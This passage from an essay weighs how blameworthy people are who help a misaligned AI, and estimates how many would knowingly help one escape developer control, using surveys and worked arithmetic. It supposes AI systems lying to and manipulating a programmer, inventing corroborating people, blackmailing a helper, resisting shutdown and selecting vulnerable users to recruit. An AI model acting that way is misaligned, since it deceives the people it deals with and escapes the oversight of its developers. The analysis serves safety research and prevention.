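Rosen's argument may excuse the courier as well as the programmer, even though the courier knew he was doing wrong. Rosen describes Bonnie, who elbows a parent with two small children into the gutter and takes their taxi in the rain. She admits that she had no right to it and says she just didn't care. Rosen suggests that she too is ignorant, because she doesn't know how much other people's interests matter. An indifferent courier could plead the same ignorance. If his indifference isn't his fault, Rosen would have to excuse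 him too, and almost nobody would be left to blame. Rosen is willing to accept that conclusion, but it could equally be a reason to reject one of his premises.

### When commitment becomes fanaticism

People often condemn a committed person as a fanatic, and philosophers disagree about what that adds. Quassim Cassam defines fanatics partly by their aims. In his account, quoted in Katsafanas's *What's so bad about fanaticism?* (2024), fanatics pursue perverted ideals, refuse to think critically about them, have unwarranted contempt for other people's ideals and interests, and will trample on both. By this definition, a person with a decent aim can't be a fanatic. Yet some radical opponents of slavery proudly called themselves fanatics, and Cassam's *Fanaticism* (2021) examines attempts to use them to rehabilitate the idea.

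Paul Katsafanas objects that if two people had exactly the same psychology and differed only in their cause, it would be strange to call only one of them a fanatic. His test case is John Brown, who wanted to end slavery. In 1856 Brown and his sons dragged five supporters of slavery from their homes and killed them with swords. Katsafanas thinks there are signs that Brown was a fanatic, even though his cause was good.

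Katsafanas thinks the fault lies in how a person holds a value. He uses "devotion" for a commitment that no argument would dislodge, and thinks it can be healthy, as it often is in parents and campaigners. A fanatic holds a value sacred, can't keep his sense of who he is without it, feels threatened when others merely disagree, and belongs to a group that shares it. The programmer acted alone, so by this standard he may be devoted rather than fanatical. If he began to see every engineer who doubted the AI as an enemy, and found others who felt the same, he would be much closer to fanaticism.

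Fanaticism in this sense makes further harm more likely, because the fanatic treats disagreement as an attack, but it doesn't make opening a server account any worse. Fanaticism also weakens his excuse, because someone who won't consider objections has not taken care over his beliefs. He also can't usually plead that he is unable to reason. Katsafanas notes in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* that fanatics often think quite well about everything except the one point they won't question.

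### A believer the AI persuaded

Suppose the programmer had no views about AI until this system falsely told him that its developer tortured copies of it for fun and that it wanted only a quiet place to exist. He is still a committed helper, but he now has some of the bookkeeper's excuse. Harman allows for this, holding that a false moral belief doesn't show that a person cares too little if it results from a blameless mistake about the facts.

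How much being deceived excuses the programmer depends on whether he took reasonable care, and his only source was the system asking for the favour. Rosen notes that we can expect more care from an expert whom others have trusted with a high-stakes decision, so an employee with access to the model should check further than a stranger would. But a capable AI could invent people to back up its claims, as the agent in the AISI exercise did when it posed as an independent reviewer. A programmer who had asked three other people, all invented by the AI, would be nearly as innocent as the bookkeeper.

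Blame also depends on whether the act would have been right if everything he believed were true. If the torture were real, he would have had a strong reason to do something, but perhaps not to release the system where nobody could examine it. If the act would have been wrong anyway, the lie only partly excuses it.

An AI might instead change what he values. Over months of conversation, it could bring him to think that human lives matter very little, without telling him anything factually false. Rosen describes a similar change in the rest of the taxi story, where Bonnie is an ordinary, considerate person until a virus rewires her brain and leaves her selfish. She can still reason, and she has an answer to every argument her neurologist tries. Rosen thinks she is blameless, because she didn't choose the virus and has reflected thoroughly since. Harman's account suggests that she is blameworthy,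 because she now really does care too little about other people.

The programmer bears some blame because he is less passive than Bonnie. He kept coming back to the conversation and could have talked to somebody else. But it seems fair to blame him less if the AI worked to persuade him while he was lonely or ill, and to blame the developer too if it knew that its system did this to people.

### A believer with good reason to pity the AI

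In another version, the AI tells no lies. Independent researchers have published evidence that systems like it may suffer, and the programmer concludes there is a 30% chance that this one does. His view is reasonable, and he acts out of concern for a being that might be in pain, which is much better than acting for money.

Alice's case applies to the developer as well as to him. Uncertainty would not excuse a company that thought there was a 30% chance its system was suffering and changed nothing, or a programmer who thought there was a 30% chance the system would hurt people and freed it anyway.

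Harman adds that a person who is unsure whether she is acting wrongly may escape blame if she has no option she is sure is permissible. The programmer usually has such an option, since he can publish what he knows, complain to a regulator or campaign for the AI's protection without putting strangers in danger. His excuse is better if the company has ignored these efforts and plans to delete the system that night.

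He might also be right about the AI's suffering, and would then have something in common with Huck, who also broke the rules for someone his society refused to count. But a misaligned AI's freedom might endanger other people, which Jim's did not. Brown is the closer parallel in that respect, since a person can be right about who is suffering and still be wrong to risk other lives.

### A believer who expects to die

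A successionist might help an AI that he expects to kill everyone, including himself. He would not be acting selfishly, and his willingness to die is good evidence that he is sincere, which can make him seem worthy of respect.

A believer who is willing to die for the cause can give up only his own life, and the other people who would die haven't agreed to give up theirs. He also has less of an excuse than any of the other believers, because he has the facts right and helps anyway, knowing that people will die. Rosen could still find him blameless if he had reached his view carefully, but Rosen's conclusion is hardest to believe in this case. His readiness to suffer for the cause also does little to excuse him, since Himmler thought of mass murder as a burden he had to bear.

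A mistake about the facts could change how much blame someone deserves. Katsafanas retells the case of Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer who killed his young daughter in the 1870s because he believed God was testing him as he had tested Abraham. Freeman held the knife up for a long time so that God could stop him, and afterwards he was sure she would rise from the dead. Someone who expects the AI to bring everyone back in a better form is a little like Freeman, because he doesn't think he is ending anyone's life for good. That makes him less cruel than someone who expects the dead to stay dead, though he has very little reason for his belief.

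Some people who want everything to end are severely depressed or psychotic. Their illness may make them less able to control their actions and therefore less blameworthy, and they need treatment more than condemnation.

### More blame and more argument

Almost all of these differences in blame are differences of degree. The exception is a bookkeeper who was deceived despite taking ordinary care, because she is not to blame at all. Even she gradually becomes more blameworthy as the warning signs accumulate.

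| Helper | Less blame if | More blame if |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | The request looked normal and she made the usual checks | She noticed that something was wrong and chose not to ask |
| Coerced | The threat was grave and the likely harm small | He could safely have reported it, or knew that people would die |
| Paid | He badly needed the money and thought the risk was tiny | He knew the danger and didn't care |
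| Committed | He had good evidence that the AI was suffering and no lawful way left to help it | He wanted people gone, or avoided evidence against his view |

A committed helper like the programmer can therefore deserve more blame than anyone else in the table, or less than the courier. Either way, there is more point in arguing with him than with the other two, because he acted on claims that others can dispute, about what the AI is, what it is owed and what he was entitled to do. The courier had no view about AI to dispute, and the teacher already wished he could refuse.

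*Extremism* (2023), a review of Cassam's book of that name, reports that he recommends engaging closely with extremists' ideas and giving them reasons to change their minds that count as reasons within their own ideology. For the programmer, that would mean starting from his concern for minds that can suffer. A misaligned AI might run millions of copies of itself, or of other systems, in worse conditions than any company would, and he has no way to check that it won't.

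Katsafanas defines a devoted person's commitment as one that no argument would dislodge, which is a reason to doubt that argument can change believers' minds. *How Nietzsche's insights can help fight fanaticism*, also by Katsafanas, traces fanatical thinking to a story of resentment against outsiders, and a believer who resents the AI's developer won't listen to its staff. But few people who sympathise with an AI are likely to be that committed, and evidence can still correct what they believe about a particular system.

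Arguing with a believer also affects how much blame he deserves later. If a researcher he trusts shows him that the AI was blackmailing the teacher, and he opens a second account anyway, he can no longer say the AI fooled him about its character. On Rosen's view, he would also need to explain why he ignored the warning.

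## How many people might knowingly help

Researchers could argue with believers one at a time if there were only a few dozen, but not if there were a million. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth. The available figures mostly cover people who risked nothing: 21,900 signed the main petition to keep GPT-4o, Levandowski claimed a couple of thousand members for his church, and a roomful of guests applauded Faggella in New York.

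A more useful number would be how many people would become committed helpers even at the risk of losing a job, losing a lot of money or going to prison. The programmer would count toward that number if he knew that opening the account was illegal.

Far more people would help an AI if it asked them than will ever do so, because most of them will never get the chance.

### A vote and an impression

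No published survey seems to have asked people whether they would help an AI escape from its developers. The oldest figure that comes close is an informal vote. In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis (2008) predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike machines with trillions of trillions of times our mental capacity. "Cosmists" would want to build them, partly as a scientist's religion. "Terrans" would oppose this for fear that the machines would exterminate us, and would attack the Cosmists before it was too late. De Garis expected the war to kill billions of people late this century. He got that number by extending the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon, a very weak basis for a forecast.

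De Garis usually ended his talks by asking listeners whether "humanity should build artilects" even though the machines "might decide, in a highly advanced form, to wipe out humanity". The vote usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. If half of all people really were Cosmists, a misaligned AI would have many potential helpers.

But people who go to a talk about godlike machines are not typical, and these voters had just heard de Garis describe how awe-inspiring the machines would be. A yes vote meant only that someone would accept a risk of extinction, and people accept risks for things they want, as mountaineers do. De Garis noticed that most people, including him, were highly ambivalent, which a yes/no vote can't show. A Cosmist also wouldn't need to help a machine escape, because de Garis forecasts that companies and defence ministries will build the artilects openly.

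AI researcher Andrew Critch has worked on the control problem since 2012. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he wrote that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seem okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He based this guess on talking to hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity "probably doesn't deserve to survive" and that AI should replace it. He also expects 1% to 10% of all humans to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people, until they die out themselves.

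Critch has probably discussed this with more developers than almost anyone, but he didn't draw a random sample or ask everyone the same question. If he talked to 300 people, 1% would be three and 10% would be 30, and he could easily remember three striking conversations as more. Someone who says in casual conversation that humanity deserves to disappear may also be showing off.

His category also includes many people who aren't committed helpers. It covers selfish people who put their own goals ahead of humanity's survival, short-sighted people who don't think beyond their next goal, and people who hate humanity, love an AI companion or regard AIs as our children. In the process he fears, the AI may obey its successionist owners, so nobody has to help it resist human control. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* replied that people who would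 strongly oppose extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. That is a good reason to doubt that a small minority could steer the whole economy towards extinction, but a person could smuggle out a model without majority support.

Other claims are vaguer. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* describes the wish to replace humanity with "posthuman" beings as "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley", which could mean 2% of people there or 40%.

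*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a small survey of AI experts, which was emailed to 1,090 people and got 111 responses. It asked about related views, though not about willingness to help an AI system. Of the respondents, 23% thought "we should develop more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible", but people can want this for other reasons, such as curing diseases. Fifty-seven percent agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about.

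AI safety researchers agreed with that statement more strongly than academics or engineers did, though only about ten of them took part. They were also the most worried about catastrophe, and most wanted artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon". So an employer who treated concern for AI welfare as a sign of disloyalty would mostly suspect the people trying hardest to prevent a disaster.

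### What people say about human extinction

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people online in the United States and China whether it would be good or bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years.

| Sample | People | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first survey | 185 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
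| China | 143 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, second survey | 251 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

If 7% of people thought extinction would be good, that would be hundreds of millions of people worldwide. However, the 6.5% in the first survey was 12 people, and allowing for chance alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

The question also didn't mention AI. Most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused a great deal of suffering. Some of those who called this good may have been thinking about pollution or cruelty to animals, and people who want nature to recover have no reason to want data centres to replace cities.

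Survey results depend heavily on which answers people can choose. In an earlier study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) let 183 Americans call extinction only "bad" or "not bad", and 22% chose "not bad". The later surveys also let people say that extinction would be neither good nor bad, and most of those who didn't call it bad chose that answer. Many of them may be indifferent, and people rarely risk prison for something they are indifferent about.

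Schubert and colleagues also tested why people object to extinction. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. Someone who cares mainly about the deaths should pick the first difference, and someone who cares mainly about losing humanity's whole future should pick the second.

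Only 23% of the British participants picked the second option. The share rose to 47% when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, and to 77% when the survivors' descendants would enjoy a utopia. The increases were smaller in an American sample, and the increase for infertility could have been due to chance.

These results suggest that most people object to extinction mainly because everyone would die, so a successionist who promises that happy AIs will fill the galaxy afterwards doesn't address their main objection. Promising that nobody would be killed might work better, but people then seem to think more about the future that humanity would lose, so he would still have a lot of persuading to do.

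In the groups that read the plain version, from 12% of Americans to 34% of Oxford students gave a different ranking. Some had probably misread the task. Others may have thought life after losing 80% of humanity would be so awful that it would be kinder if nobody survived. That view is about suffering and would give them no reason to help an AI.

It is also unsafe to count people who reject warnings about AI as people who might knowingly help it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the 26% of people who disagreed with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of these, 36% said other problems were more important, often climate change, and 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction.

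Better data may come from ORI's *The End of the World*, a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding until 2028. Its plan includes nationally representative surveys on human extinction and allows for the possibility that some people are indifferent to it or even in favour. But the project covers every cause from asteroids to pandemics, so it may not show how many people would want an AI to win.

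### The public mood

Americans have become less friendly towards AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults conducted that March. Of those polled, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. Eighty percent were concerned about AI, and only 6% were very excited about it.

Enthusiasm was more common among some groups, such as people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Of these, 12% were very excited, but 50% were very concerned, compared with 38% of all adults. In the same poll, 15% of people said they would take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. Following an AI's instructions for a salary while a human company stays in charge is very different from defying the company for the AI's sake.

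Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* reports an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity. Almost all who expect these outcomes presumably dread them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, and panicked online.

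But averages can hide a small group of supporters. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had 1,100 people rate statements about AI in ten years' time. The statement that AI "can no longer be controlled by humans" averaged −45.8%, where −100% is the most negative rating possible. The statement that AI "knows my secrets" averaged −45.7%, so people may not have thought very hard about either. If 1% of the participants had given uncontrollable AI the highest possible rating, the average would have risen by only about 1.5 points.

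Fear of AI and sympathy for it can also grow together. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that Americans' moral concern for AI and their sense of threat from it both increased between 2021 and 2023, as did support for banning technologies related to AI sentience. Someone who thinks a machine could suffer may not want anyone to build it.

### Why polls overcount rare opinions

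Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they would help an AI escape, yes or no. Suppose also that 1% would help, but 4% of respondents click an answer without reading the question. About half of those 40 people will choose yes by accident, and about ten of the other 960 will choose it and mean it. About 30 people, or 3%, therefore answer yes, which is three times the true share, and two-thirds of those answers are accidental.

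If t is the true share and c is the share who answer carelessly, the formula is

reported share = (1 − c) × t + c/2

If half of people hold an opinion, the careless answers cancel out and the survey shows 50%. If only 1% hold it, nearly all the errors push the result up, because 990 of every 1,000 people could say yes by mistake and only ten could say no. If one person in 10,000 held it, the survey would still show about 2%, so an ordinary poll can't be used to distinguish a very rare opinion from one that nobody holds.

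Some people give false answers in surveys. When the Pew Research Center asked people in an online survey that anyone could join whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of adults under 30 said yes. Some of them were probably joking or rushing through to get paid. Researchers can add questions like this to identify and remove some of these people. Quinnipiac University's live interviewers also make careless answers less likely, but people may be less willing to admit a shocking opinion aloud to someone.

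Even people who read the questions can agree with conflicting statements. In the YouGov survey, 61% thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it would likely become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% of respondents must have called both likely.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the 7% who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good. The question had three answers, so if 4% of people had clicked at random, that would have added only a little over one percentage point to the total. About one in five would have had to answer at random to produce the whole 7%.

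### From sympathy to action

Most people who sympathise with a cause never do much for it. The sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied how sympathy leads to action in a 1987 paper about a huge march in The Hague. The Dutch peace movement held the march in October 1983 to oppose the deployment of American cruise missiles. Klandermans and Oegema interviewed just over 100 people in a community near Amsterdam before and after it.

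| Step | Share of everyone interviewed |
|---|---|
| Sympathised with the movement's aims | 74% |
| Also heard from the organisers or other supporters | 59% |
| Also intended to go | 10% |
| Went | 4% |

About one sympathiser in 18 went on a legal and popular march that took a day. The largest drop came when most of the people who had heard about the march decided not to go. More than half of those who meant to go then stayed at home because of things like illness or work.

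Helping a misaligned AI would be illegal and lonely, so the drop could easily be steeper. But opening a server account is much quicker than going on a march, and the programmer may think the AI's survival depends on him alone, whereas a marcher knows the crowd will look the same without him.

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that radical opinion and radical action need separate explanations, and they describe each as a pyramid. In the opinion pyramid, most people are neutral, fewer sympathise with a cause, fewer still justify violence for it, and a handful feel a personal duty to commit it. In the action pyramid, most people do nothing, some campaign legally, some break the law, and a very few kill. Most people who justify violence never act on that view, and some who join a violent group had no strong opinions beforehand but followed a friend or wanted excitement.

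A count of successionists would miss some people who would help an AI. For example, a user might do a small favour for a chatbot she likes, then a larger one, and only later come to believe that AIs deserve to be free.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese new religious movement, shows how few members of even a violent group take part in its violence. In March 1995, five of its members released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains while five others drove their getaway cars. They killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, and more than 1,000 of them had left their families and given the group everything they owned.

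The ten men at the scene were one in 1,000 of the membership, or about one in 100 of those who had given up everything. More people planned the attack and made the sarin, and prosecutors eventually charged about 190 members, or around 2%, with various crimes. But these figures don't show how many members were willing. The leaders kept the plan secret and chose people they trusted, so most members never had to decide whether to take part. An AI looking for helpers might be just as selective.

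### A worked estimate

The available evidence allows only a rough calculation, and most of the inputs are guesses. The table starts with the share of people who say human extinction would be good and applies it to the United States.

| Step | Share who pass it | Basis | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | | Official population, rounded | 270 million |
| Think extinction would be good | 6% | About 7% in small online surveys, corrected for careless answers | 16.2 million |
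| Want AI to take humanity's place | 10% | Assumed | 1.62 million |
| Would back an AI whose developers were trying to stop it, without proof of its worth | 10% | Assumed | 162,000 |
| Would take a serious personal risk if it asked | 1% | Assumed, and lower than for the peace march | 1,620 |

The third step removes many people because they accept succession only under certain conditions. *Should The Future Be Human?* is open to AI successors that are conscious, exist as distinct individuals and care about things like art and philosophy, but doesn't expect such AIs to appear by default. A reader who agreed with it might tell a pollster that AI replacing humanity could be acceptable, and still report a misaligned AI to the police.

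The total of about 1,600 depends almost entirely on the three assumed shares. It falls to 162 if only one person in 1,000 would take the risk at the last step, and rises to 16,200 if one in ten would. Making all three shares ten times smaller leaves one or two people in the country, and making them ten times larger gives 1.6 million.

Both extremes are unlikely if the three guesses are independent, because some will probably be too high and others too low. Independent errors in a product combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle once they are measured in powers of ten:

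√(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50

That gives a range from roughly 30 to 80,000. But the guesses may not be independent. If people take the interests of AIs much more seriously than assumed here, all three would be too low.

The table also leaves out people who would hate to see humanity die out, who could include the programmer and a user who wants to save her companion. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 5% of adults said they had used AI for companionship, which would be 13.5 million people. If 10% of them are deeply attached to one chatbot, 10% of those would stand by it after learning that it was resisting human control, and 1% of those would take a serious risk for it, that gives another 1,350 people. The two totals are similar only because the assumed shares are the same, so they don't support each other.

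Experiments could replace some of these guesses. Researchers could pay volunteers to work with a chatbot for a few weeks, then have it ask them to hide a copy of its files from the research team, at the cost of part of their pay. The researchers could then count how many people agreed, refused or reported the request. People might behave differently when more than their pay was at stake, but the result would still be much better evidence than a question about extinction.

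### Why skill and access may matter more

An AI that needed a server account would gain a lot from its first helper and very little from its thousandth. Some jobs, such as copying a model out of a secure building, are impossible for almost everyone, however devoted they are.

Aum's attack also depended on a few people with unusual skills, and more members without those skills would have made no difference. A chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, worked out how to make the sarin, and one of the five men who released it, Ikuo Hayashi, was a heart surgeon.

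The same arithmetic applies to a company. Suppose 1,000 of its employees could get at a powerful model. If Critch is right, between 10 and 100 of them feel okay with causing human extinction. Applying the last two shares from the table leaves 0.01 to 0.1 of a person, or a 1% to 10% chance that the company employs somebody who would knowingly help. Across ten such companies, the chance of at least one such employee would be between about 10% and 63%. These figures are no more reliable than Critch's impression and the two guesses, but they show that a single employee could be a more serious worry than 1,600 strangers.

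Willing strangers are also hard to find. If 1,620 American adults would help, that is about one in 167,000. An AI that wrote to people at random would have to approach roughly that many to find one helper. If only 1% of them reported it, there would be more than 1,600 reports, and the AI would probably lose its server long before it found anyone willing to help.

An AI that could pick its targets would do much better. Suppose it read people's posts or talked to them for months, and narrowed its search to a group in which one person in 100 would help. It would need about 100 approaches, and if each carried a 1% chance of a report, the chance of getting through them all without one would be

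0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The number of willing people matters less than how easily an AI can recognise them. Petition signatures, public posts about AI rights and logs of intimate conversations would all help it do so. Companies can't stop people from posting their opinions, but they can limit what their systems learn about users from old conversations.

### What would raise or lower the number

More people would probably be willing to help an AI system if long relationships with chatbots became more common, or if scientists found good evidence that some AIs suffer. The number would also rise if helping took less courage, for example if people only had to leave a program running on a laptop overnight.

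Public hostility to AI would probably reduce the number of people who knowingly help. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and people who have lost their jobs to an AI seem unlikely to risk prison to help one. A widely reported case in which an AI deceived and harmed its helpers might deter more people than any argument would. But hostility could also make the remaining sympathisers more determined, if they came to see AIs as a persecuted group.

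A company can give a new chatbot personality to millions of people in a day, so a survey that found almost no willing helpers one year might be a poor guide to the next.
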